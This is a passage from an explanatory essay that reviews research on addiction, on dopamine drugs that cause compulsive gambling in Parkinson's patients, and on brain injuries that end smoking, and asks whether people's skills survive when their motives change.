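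*Taking Care of Business*, Johnson's 1985 book on the same study, reports that many of the users earned part of their heroin as middlemen. They "steered" customers to a dealer, "touted" to find customers for a particular dealer, or "copped", carrying money and drugs between a buyer and a dealer who rarely met. One person might do all three in a single sale. Neville, aged 32, earned $50 a day from a dealer for jobs such as holding drugs and counting money. He also stole $20 to $50 a day from the dealer, took some of the heroin from customers' bags, and bought about $35 worth from him. He needed some social skill to keep that arrangement going.

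The researchers saw some of these abilities firsthand. When former participants came to the research office asking for money, staff would send them to a colleague who was out. The visitors often tracked the colleague down and usually left with a dollar or two. About 85% of the people who agreed to take part also kept nine appointments, for $10 each.

Persistence may explain more of their success than skill does. Daily users, who took heroin on six or seven days a week, made over $11,000 a year in cash from crime, while people who used it on two days a week or fewer made less than $5,000. Johnson and colleagues found that, for crimes other than drug dealing, daily users earned more only because they committed crimes on more days. They didn't commit more crimes per day or make more from each one. In the rough formula for performance, daily users had a higher *E*, but there is no sign that a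 stronger desire for heroin had given them better heuristics for theft.

The study also can't show what its participants could do before they used heroin. The recruiters looked for people who routinely committed crimes, so they would have missed anyone too disorganised to steal and anyone who paid for heroin from a regular wage.

These users also seemed unable to apply their abilities outside the drug trade. Most were poor enough to qualify for government support, but Johnson reports that requirements such as filling in forms seemed to be "beyond their comprehension or ability". This could mean that their skills were narrow, but it could also reflect their circumstances. Many had little schooling and no legal address, and a cheque arriving next month would do little for someone already in withdrawal.

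Harold, a 40-year-old former heroin user, received welfare and took methadone, a prescribed substitute for heroin. He repaired broken furniture from the street, painted birds that a visiting researcher compared with Audubon's, and built a five-foot model rocket from scrap metal, with a working motor and Christmas lights. He sold the rocket to the researcher for $25. He had lost his family through his years of addiction, but he could evidently still make things.

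Other researchers have found users with steadier lives. Walters, in *"Taking Care of Business" Updated*, described men who used heroin daily but whose days were in some respects ordinary. *I always kept a job* (2010), based on 30 interviews and 109 surveys in and around Detroit, found that many active users kept a regular routine and felt they were managing the risks. In Ukraine, *A qualitative exploration of daily path and daily routine* describes Sergiy, who worked full-time at a plastics company while using drugs three or four times a day. He and three colleagues pooled their money and sometimes used drugs together in the locker room.

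William Halsted, one of the leading American surgeons of his time, is a better test of whether an old skill survives, because he stayed in the same profession. Johns Hopkins at first gave him only a minor post because a senior colleague knew about his addiction. His work was so brilliant that he soon became chief of surgery, according to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy. His colleague William Osler assumed that nobody could take morphine and do so much, but about six months after the promotion he saw Halsted in a severe chill and realised that he was still taking it. Halsted's case shows that someone can take opioids regularly and still be an excellent surgeon. However, he apparently still wanted to be a surgeon, so morphine was at most an additional aim.

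### How much ability do drugs take away?

Laboratory tests show more impairment than Halsted's career suggests. They often measure memory and executive function, which includes planning, holding back impulses and switching between tasks. *Widespread and Sustained Cognitive Deficits in Alcoholism* (Stavro, Pelletier and Potvin, 2013) pooled 62 studies of people with alcoholism. During the first month of sobriety, people had medium-sized deficits in 11 of the 12 kinds of ability examined. A medium-sized deficit is about half a standard deviation, so the average person with alcoholism would score below about 69% of the comparison group. The deficits changed little during the first year but were small in people who had been sober for longer.

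The results for other drugs are similar in size. Baldacchino and colleagues (2012) found medium deficits among long-term opioid users in verbal working memory, verbal fluency and the control of risk-taking, but no robust evidence of impairment in other areas. In a 2018 meta-analysis of methamphetamine users, Potvin and colleagues found moderate deficits in most abilities, including executive function and memory, and larger deficits in social cognition, which includes reading other people's feelings. This last finding is hard to reconcile with the street hustler's reputation for reading people, although the Harlem studies concerned mainly heroin and did not measure this skill.

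Carl Hart and colleagues argued in 2012 that researchers had overstated the effects of methamphetamine. Users often scored below the comparison group, but their scores mostly fell within the normal range for their age and education. Their abilities could still have declined, since someone can drop from the 60th percentile to the 40th and remain well within the normal range.

A low score may be due to the drug, to a difference that existed before the drug use, or to low effort. Karen Ersche and colleagues (2012) looked for earlier differences by testing 50 people dependent on stimulants, 50 of their siblings who were not, and 50 unrelated volunteers. Both the dependent people and their siblings were poor at stopping an action they had begun. The drug can't have caused the siblings' difficulty, so part of what looks like damage may be a family trait that makes addiction more likely.

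Following the same people over time gives better evidence of harm from the drug itself. Vonmoos and colleagues (2014) tested 57 cocaine users twice, a year apart, and measured the drug in their hair. Users who had greatly increased their intake scored worse the second time, particularly on working memory, while those who had cut down scored slightly better. Those who had stopped scored about as well as people who had never used the drug, although working memory recovered less in people who had started young. Family traits alone can't explain these changes. But few users stopped, and those who did may have improved partly because they slept better or found a job.

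The same caution applies to recovery from alcoholism. Stavro and colleagues grouped studies by how long participants had been sober, and people who can stay sober for a year may have been less impaired to begin with.

Effort is the least well understood of the three causes. The payment experiments described earlier suggest that paying adults who are already trying does little to raise their scores. A man who wants to leave the test and find heroin may not be trying. If payment raised such men's scores much more than other people's, low effort would explain part of their deficit.

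Even a deficit caused entirely by a drug would be little evidence for or against the co-shaped model, because these tests mainly measure general abilities (*K*), not goal-specific heuristics (*H*) such as a nurse's habit of noticing that a patient looks worse. To find out whether a new aim had weakened that habit, researchers would need to compare a nurse who had become addicted with one who had the same memory loss from another cause but had kept her old aims.

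### Wanting more without liking more

Many users take drugs because they enjoy them or because withdrawal is unbearable, but neither reason explains why people relapse months after withdrawal has ended. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review an explanation they first proposed in 1993. It is based on incentive salience, the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on behaviour, which can differ from how pleasant the reward is. They call this pull "wanting", and it depends on the chemical messenger dopamine.

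According to their theory, repeated, intermittent drug use makes part of the dopamine system more reactive in vulnerable people, and this change can last for years after they stop. Because dopamine produces "wanting" but not pleasure, the person wants the drug more even if they enjoy it no more than before. The wanting comes in bursts, especially when the person sees a cue such as a syringe or an old dealer.

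The idea came from experiments in which researchers destroyed 98% to 99% of the dopamine in key areas of rats' brains. The rats no longer ate, drank or pursued any reward, but they still licked their lips normally when someone put sugar water into their mouths. They apparently still liked sugar without "wanting" it.

Some of the human evidence is self-reported. In one study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed an alcohol disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Robinson and Berridge emphasise that, in their theory, "wanting" must outgrow pleasure, but pleasure need not fade.

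Some neuroscientists instead attribute addiction mainly to withdrawal and distress, and others think that drug-taking becomes a habit. Robinson and Berridge accept that all of these can contribute, along with poor self-control, but they doubt that habit is the central problem. Buying drugs often means finding money and a new supplier under difficult circumstances, and a fixed routine couldn't deal with problems that change from day to day.

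This last argument also supports the swappable-goal model. It suggests that a craving, even one the person regrets, can supply a goal to the same planning process that once helped them find a flat or a job. It doesn't show that the process works as well as it used to.

### A new aim, or a pull against the old ones?

Whether addiction gives people a new terminal aim depends on whether "wanting" a drug amounts to having it as an aim. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes ordinary wanting, which is a desire with a goal the person can state, from "wanting", which has less to do with such goals and more to do with cues that suddenly seem attractive.

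In one experiment, cocaine users could press either of two buttons. On one day, one button delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users said both were worthless and often insisted they were pressing both equally, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more.

Hume's errand test gives a strange result here because the users didn't believe the button would get them anything, so as far as they knew, pressing it wasn't a means to pleasure. It seems just as wrong to call the tiny dose a terminal aim when they denied having chosen it. More plausibly, something influenced their behaviour without being an aim.

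The Harlem users, by contrast, knew what they wanted and planned how to get it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 distinction between willing and unwilling addicts helps to sort such people. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wishes the craving would not move him to act, while a willing addict is content to be moved by it. The willing addict comes close to having a new terminal aim, so he belongs in the bottom row of the aim-by-task table. The unwilling addict belongs in the top row because he still has his old aims, even though a strong craving works against them.

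Both unwilling and willing addicts appear to exist. Robinson and Berridge describe people who take drugs despite a sincere desire to quit. Johnson found that heroin users often recognised their dependence but denied that they needed treatment or any change in their lives. This doesn't prove that they were willing addicts, since some may have wanted to stop but seen no prospect of it. The same person may also change from unwilling to willing within a day.

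An unwilling addict resembles Jackson, the former white supremacist who shouted at his daughter, in that both act against what they want on reflection. But Jackson had once sincerely believed in white supremacy, while an addict may never have thought that heroin was worth living for.

### Do people with addictions still respond to alternatives?

Contingency management rewards people when urine tests show that they have stayed off a drug. The rewards should make little difference if the drug has replaced all of their other aims. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers*, which discusses the evidence that addiction is voluntary, cites a 1991 study by Stephen Higgins and colleagues. In that study, cocaine users whose treatment included rewards stayed abstinent for longer than those in a 12-step programme, the approach that Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) developed.

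The two groups in that study had different counselling as well as different rewards, so in 1994 Higgins's team gave 40 people the same behavioural treatment and randomly assigned half of them to also receive vouchers for negative drug tests. The voucher group averaged 11.7 weeks of continuous abstinence in the 24-week programme, compared with 6.0 weeks in the other group. A 2006 meta-analysis by Prendergast and colleagues found an average benefit of 0.42 standard deviations across 47 comparisons, but the benefit faded after treatment ended, which suggests that rewards compete with the desire for the drug but don't remove it.

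In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, most rats gave up cocaine when they could have a sweetened drink instead, although a few preferred the drug. The researchers suggest that many laboratory rats take cocaine only because they have no better option, and that a minority may be truly vulnerable to addiction.

The psychologist Gene Heyman used such evidence to argue, in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), that addicts are making choices that look good one day at a time and turn out badly over months. His reasoning can be put into a small model with invented numbers. Let *n* be the number of days in the past 30 on which a woman used the drug:

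value of a day with the drug = 12 − 0.3*n*

value of a day without it = 10 − 0.3*n*

On any day, she gains 2 points by using the drug. But each day of use makes later days worse, because she loses money, health and friends. Each day is worth 3 if she uses it every day, when *n* is 30, and 10 if she never uses it. She will keep using it as long as she compares only today's options, and she may stop if something, such as a threat to take away her children, makes her compare whole months. On this account, she still has her other aims and the ability to act on them.

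The best-known evidence for Heyman's side comes from American soldiers. In 1971 President Nixon feared that thousands of heroin addicts were about to come home from Vietnam. The White House's drug office recruited the sociologist Lee Robins to find out what became of them, according to *The "Lee Robins Study" and Its Legacy, Part One* (2012). *Natural Recovery from Heroin Addiction* describes how her team interviewed 898 men 8 to 12 months after their return.

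| | Share |
|---|---|
| **All the men** | |
| Used any narcotic in Vietnam | 45% |
| Used heroin in Vietnam | 34% |
| Addicted in Vietnam | 20% |
| Tried heroin in their first year home | 10% |
| Addicted in their first year home | 1% |
| **Men addicted in Vietnam** | |
| Addicted in their first year home | 5% |
| Addicted at some time in their first three years home | 12% |
| Used heroin again at least once | Almost half |

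The table combines figures from that review, from *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (2017) and from *What the Infamous Heroin Study Said*, a commentary that quotes Robins's later results. People sometimes quote 1% for the first year and sometimes 5%. Both figures are consistent, because 1% of all the men is 5% of the 20% who had been addicted.

Treatment probably doesn't explain why so few relapsed. According to *Vietnam*, an encyclopedia article on the follow-up study, treatment worked no better for these men than for men who had become addicted in the United States. Most had apparently stopped because heroin was less available at home and they had more reasons to avoid it. Almost half of the addicted men tried heroin again, but most of those did not become addicted again.

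Markus Heilig and colleagues, who defended the view that addiction is a brain disease in a 2021 paper, pointed out that people recover from many diseases, and that surveys with high recovery rates include many mild cases. The soldiers' recovery also fits Robinson and Berridge's theory quite well. They think that many users never become sensitised, and that even sensitised people react less strongly away from the places where they took the drug. Flight attendants who smoke, for instance, typically don't crave cigarettes until a long flight is nearly over. When the soldiers went home across the Pacific, they got away from almost everything that reminded them of heroin.

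Robinson and Berridge agree with Heyman that addicts can respond to incentives and often resist. They still call some addiction compulsive, because a person may have to resist an unusually strong urge again and again, and one failure may be enough for a relapse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a man has a 99% chance of resisting each temptation and faces 300 in a year. If his chances are the same each time and independent of one another:

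chance of never giving in = 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

He resists almost every time he is tempted but still has about a 95% chance of using the drug at least once that year. Heyman could accept this arithmetic, so much of the disagreement is about whether to call the result a choice. Both sides can agree that many people with addictions still care about other things and will act on them when the alternatives are good enough.

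### Recovered addicts as counsellors

Some people who stop using drugs become counsellors who help others stop. J. David Brown studied them in *The Professional Ex-* (1991) and found that they used their old identity to build a new career, rather than simply leaving it behind. He described four stages, in which people imitated their own therapist, felt a calling to the work, reorganised their lives around the new role, and gained formal credentials.

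Former addicts who feel called to counselling seem to have a new terminal aim, though helping others may also be a means of staying sober, as many members of AA believe it is. The work also seems to be a new task, since counsellors earn credentials for it. A counsellor who once lied to his own doctor may be quick to notice when a client is lying, but he has to learn how to run a group session, as former extremists do.

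In the Harlem study, former heroin users applied their old knowledge to an easier task. The researchers had abandoned an attempt at a random sample, so they relied on former users with good street reputations, who knew where to find active users, could tell which ones were suitable, and persuaded enough of them to take part. Some old habits survived too. Staff had to refuse when someone came into the research office selling stolen goods, but Johnson and colleagues recall that a field worker would then claim to have an important errand and follow the seller down the street. Buying stolen goods was also common in the neighbourhood among people who had never used heroin, so this is only limited evidence about addiction.

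Outcomes are a better test of the counsellors' abilities. In a 2020 Cochrane review, John Kelly, Keith Humphreys and Marica Ferri found that about 42% of people in structured programmes to get them involved in AA were continuously abstinent after a year, compared with 35% in other established treatments. This is good evidence for AA, whose members support one another without pay, but professionals usually ran the programmes, so it doesn't measure the skill of recovered addicts.

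John Culbreth's 2000 review looked at that more directly by comparing counsellors who had recovered from addiction with counsellors who had never been addicted. The two groups' clients did about equally well. A history of addiction therefore doesn't seem to give counsellors a large advantage, and any harm from the drugs doesn't seem to have made those who entered the profession worse at the job. But people whose memory or judgement never recovered are less likely to have qualified.

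## What happens when a medicine or a brain injury changes one motive?

People who use heroin or cocaine usually chose to try it, but some patients gain or lose a strong desire without any such choice. In Parkinson's disease, the brain loses cells that make dopamine, and movement becomes slow and shaky. Certain medicines for the disease can cause compulsive gambling, buying, eating or sexual behaviour. A stroke can end a smoker's wish to smoke within a day.

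These cases come closest to the experiment of changing one desire in an adult and seeing what else changes. The cause is physical, so a persuasive recruiter or a failing career can't explain the new behaviour. The patients who took a medicine only wanted to control a tremor. Doctors can also withdraw a medicine. If a patient's work got worse on the drug and recovered within weeks of stopping it, ageing or years of neglect couldn't explain the decline.

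Suppose such a medicine makes an accountant gamble compulsively. On the swappable-goal model, she should still be able to do her clients' accounts as well as ever, and she could use the same skill to find money for betting. On the co-shaped model, she should get worse at spotting suspicious invoices if gambling has displaced the aims that maintained that skill, and the skill should recover when she stops taking the drug. That prediction is weaker if she keeps her old aims alongside the new urge.

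### Gambling as a side effect

The standard treatment for Parkinson's is levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. Dopamine agonists, such as pramipexole and ropinirole, instead activate dopamine receptors directly. *Dopamine Agonists and Pathologic Behaviors* (Kelley, Duker and Chiu, 2012) traces the compulsions to one type of receptor, called D3, to which both drugs bind strongly. D3 receptors are plentiful in the limbic system, a group of brain regions involved in emotion and reward. In rodents, they seem to control the bursts of dopamine activity that follow something new or a cue associated with a drug. Overstimulating them could therefore give someone an unusually strong urge to play a slot machine, which would be incentive salience caused by a prescribed drug.

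Levodopa alone rarely causes these behaviours, which supports the explanation. Bromocriptine, an older agonist that doesn't favour D3, also has few reported cases, but doctors prescribed it less often.

In the largest study of how common the compulsions are, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) interviewed 3,090 patients. The researchers selected patients at random during scheduled visits to clinics in the United States and Canada, with support from a drug manufacturer, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*. Of the patients taking an agonist, 17.1% had at least one of the four compulsions, compared with 6.9% of those who had not taken one for at least six months. If the drugs caused the whole difference of 10.2 percentage points, they would account for about 60% of the cases among users (10.2 ÷ 17.1).

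Nobody assigned the drugs at random, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found a similar gap among 470 patients in Luxembourg (15.4% against 6.9%), again without random assignment. Personality also matters. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, found that those with compulsions were more likely to have had an impulsive personality or an earlier problem of the same kind.

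Longer treatment increases the risk. Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2017), in *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use*, followed 412 French patients for up to six years, and nearly half of them had a compulsion at some point. The model that best fitted the data included both the average daily dose and the total time on the drug:

odds = starting odds × 1.35^*d* × 1.71^*t*

Here *d* is how many standard deviations a patient's average dose is above the mean, and *t* is the same for time on the drug. Suppose, for illustration, that a patient at the mean on both would have a 20% risk (odds of 0.25). If she were one standard deviation above the mean on both, her odds would be 0.25 × 1.35 × 1.71 = 0.58, a risk of about 37%.

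The effect of dose is less consistent. *Impulse control and correlation to dopamine agonist serum concentrations*, a 2025 study, found more compulsive symptoms in patients on higher doses of ropinirole, but no such relationship for pramipexole. In the French study, compulsions remained common even among patients who had cut their dose by more than half.

Stopping the drug works better. French patients who stopped no longer differed significantly from those who had never taken an agonist, and Kelley and colleagues write that the behaviours typically go away, though in some patients they persist. There is fairly little evidence on recovery. Kon, Ueno and colleagues (2018) reviewed it in *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease* and counted only four earlier reports on how often the behaviours disappear.

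### More desire or less self-control?

A patient might gamble because he wants to gamble more or because he is worse at resisting the urge. Only the first is a change of motive. Kelley and colleagues favour an explanation close to the first, pointing out that most patients develop one particular compulsion and don't show the widespread rash decisions of someone who has lost impulse control in general.

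Studies comparing the thinking of patients with and without compulsions have given mixed results. Gabriella Santangelo and colleagues (2009) found that Parkinson's patients who gambled compulsively did worse on tests of executive function than those who didn't. Chiara Siri and colleagues (2010) found no such deficit. When Alice Martini and colleagues (2018) pooled the research, patients with compulsions were worse at switching between rules and at making decisions about rewards, but there was little sign of a general decline in thinking. Most of a patient's general ability therefore seems to survive the new urge, although gambling requires good judgement about rewards, which is one of the weak areas.

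The drug may cause some of that weakness directly. Kelley and colleagues describe an experiment with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people choose cards from four decks. Some decks pay large, frequent rewards but lose money overall because of occasional heavy losses. Patients off their medication gradually learned to avoid those decks, while patients on it kept choosing them. None of these patients had a compulsion, so the drug can apparently make people learn less from their losses without giving them a new desire. If a compulsive gambler's investments also go badly, we can't assume wanting to gamble damaged his financial skill.

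Marín-Lahoz, Pagonabarraga and colleagues (2018), in *Parkinson's Disease*, concluded that impulsivity makes the compulsions more severe but doesn't cause them. On this account, the drug produces the urge, and self-control affects how much damage the urge does. But they assessed each patient only once, which gives weak evidence about causes, and they excluded anyone already known to have a compulsion, who might have been among the most impulsive.

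These tests, like those given to drug users, mainly measured general abilities, but court records give some evidence about work and money.

### An investor and a solicitor

In *Marc L. Mancini v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, a US Tax Court opinion, Holmes (2019) describes a Californian with Parkinson's who had saved carefully and invested shrewdly in Los Angeles property. Mancini gambled occasionally, never more than $100 at a time. In 2006 his neurologist prescribed pramipexole. By 2008 the daily dose had risen from 0.375 to 4.5 milligrams, and Mancini had begun to gamble heavily. Over two years he emptied his bank accounts and lost all but $10,000 of his retirement savings. In 2010 his wife and daughter told the neurologist, who took him off the drug. The compulsions stopped, and Mancini went back to gambling as little as before.

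This reversal is much cleaner than any among the converts or former extremists. However, Mancini's evidence came from a lawsuit in which he wanted to deduct his losses from his taxes, so he had a reason to blame the drug. The drug also changed more than one thing. He vacuumed a lot, spent a week obsessing over which mattress to buy, and began falling asleep at the wheel.

He also seemed to get worse at selling property. He accepted $995,000 for a house he thought was worth nearly $1.2 million, and $90,000 for a property he valued at $300,000. On the co-shaped model, his skill as an investor might have weakened once he cared more about gambling than about building wealth. But he needed money quickly to pay gambling debts, and a quick sale usually means a lower price. He also liked the tenants who bought the house, and he felt indebted to the other buyer, who had cared for his mother. He may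 still have known what the properties would fetch on the open market.

Andrew Taylor's case is more informative about professional skill because he kept working. Taylor was a solicitor near Manchester who specialised in wills, trusts and powers of attorney, which let one person manage another's affairs. He learned in 2010 that he had Parkinson's. Titheradge and Burns report in *'My husband stole £600k for sex and antiques'* that his doctors put him on pramipexole. Between May 2011 and July 2013 he stole £624,000 from clients, many of them elderly people with dementia, and spent it on sex workers, webcam sites and collectables. He pleaded guilty to fraud in 2015, and the judge sent him to prison for four years.

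Taylor's ordinary work seems not to have suffered. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's *Solicitors Regulation Authority v Andrew John Taylor* (2016) quotes a medical report that concluded his judgement at work was unaffected "other than clients' finances". According to Today's Wills and Probate's *Cautionary tale of the £600k, six year spending spree*, the sentencing judge thought the drugs had probably caused the compulsive behaviour, but said that Taylor was still "competently conducting his business".

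If so, a powerful urge lasted for two years without noticeably damaging a lawyer's skill, as the swappable-goal model predicts. But the judge and the psychiatrist were assessing his responsibility for the thefts, not comparing his wills with those he had drafted ten years earlier. The co-shaped model could also explain the result, because Taylor may have cared about his ordinary work as much as ever.

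The case is weaker evidence that he could use his skill for the new purpose. His profession gave him access to the money, but the tribunal called the fraud unsophisticated. He moved large sums into his personal bank account, and suspicious activity there eventually brought in the police. He told his wife and colleagues that he had received a windfall. A solicitor with thirty years' experience could presumably have designed a fraud that was harder to detect. Perhaps he didn't need to, since the simple method worked for two years, or perhaps the urges left him little patience for planning.

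Neither man is likely to have gained a new terminal aim. Mancini already gambled a little. Taylor had used webcam sites about once a week before his diagnosis, and his taste for antiques suited a lifelong interest in history. The drug seems to have strengthened desires they already had until these overrode others. Taylor's daughter said that he never forgave himself, so his old values apparently survived too. Like the unwilling addict, he belongs in the top row of the aim-by-task table.

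### Losing the urge to smoke

Brain injuries can do the opposite and remove a desire. Nasir Naqvi and colleagues (2007) studied 69 people who smoked when they suffered brain damage. In 19 of them, the damage included the insula, a region deep in the side of the brain that helps people feel what is happening in their bodies. The researchers wanted to know who had stopped smoking easily, in less than a day, without relapsing or feeling any further urge.

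| | Insula damaged | Damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers at the time of the injury | 19 | 50 |
| Stopped smoking | 13 | 19 |
| Stopped easily and lost the urge | 12 | 4 |

Smokers with insula damage were much more likely to lose the urge (63%) than those without it (8%). One man had smoked more than 40 cigarettes a day, enjoyed them and had no plans to stop. After his stroke, he said, his body "forgot the urge to smoke".

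Smokers in both groups could have quit for fear of another stroke, so that fear is unlikely to explain the difference between them. A bigger weakness is that the researchers asked people to remember how quitting had felt, often years later. Follow-up studies of stroke patients have had conflicting results. Amir Abdolahi and colleagues (2015) found that about 70% of smokers with insula damage had stopped after three months, compared with 37% of other smokers, but Przemyslaw Bienkowski and colleagues (2010) found no such difference in Poland.

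Juho Joutsa and colleagues (2022) studied 129 people who were smokers when they had a brain injury. The injuries that ended the addiction were in many different places, so location alone may not explain why some injuries have this effect. The researchers used brain scans of healthy volunteers to work out which regions each damaged area normally communicates with. The injuries that ended addiction tended to share a pattern of connections, which involved the insula and parts of the frontal lobes. The pattern was specific to measures of addiction, which suggests that someone can lose a craving without a broad loss of ability. But the scans showed only the average connections in healthy brains, and the patients' own connections may have differed before or after the injury.

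Most of the insula patients who quit smoking lost their urges almost at once, unlike the former white supremacists who still felt the pull of their old beliefs after many years. On the co-shaped model, a habit such as reaching for a cigarette after coffee should be able to outlive the desire that created it, but these patients' urges didn't last. A defender of the model could reply that the injury damaged the mechanism through which all those habits produced urges, which is different from a person deciding that an old aim was wrong. That seems reasonable, so the sudden loss of a craving doesn't imply that people can change their deeper values as cleanly.

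### Turning down the desire for alcohol

The effects of a drug may be temporary, unlike those of a brain injury. GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide, imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite. Doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity, and some patients have reported losing interest in alcohol as well. Christian Hendershot and colleagues (2025) tested this in 48 adults with alcohol use disorder who were not seeking treatment. Half received weekly injections of low-dose semaglutide for nine weeks, and the others received a placebo.

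When the researchers later offered participants their preferred drinks in a laboratory, the semaglutide group drank less. In daily life, this group reported weaker cravings and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they drank on about as many days as the placebo group. Semaglutide seems to have weakened the desire for alcohol without removing it. In an earlier, larger trial, Mette Klausen and colleagues (2022) gave 127 people with alcohol use disorder either a related drug, exenatide, or a placebo for 26 weeks. Exenatide did not significantly reduce heavy drinking overall.

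Neither trial was designed to test whether people kept the skills they had built around alcohol. Most drinkers have few such skills, and most smokers have few built around smoking. Someone who stops wanting cigarettes still has the family, career and beliefs that shaped most of what he can do. Losing an appetite is therefore a much smaller change than losing the purpose of one's life, and it should leave most skills intact under either model.

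Wine tasters would be a better test, because they have spent years building a skill around something they enjoy. Researchers could ask tasters who were about to start a GLP-1 drug for medical reasons to identify wines blind, then test them again while they were on the drug and after they stopped, and compare them with tasters who never took it. If a taster no longer wanted wine but could still tell a Burgundy from a Barolo, her skill would have survived the loss of the desire that helped build it. If she did worse, the drug might have dulled her sense of taste or made her feel sick. Researchers could check for this by giving her an unfamiliar tasting task, such as ranking salt solutions by strength, where years of loving wine should give her little advantage.
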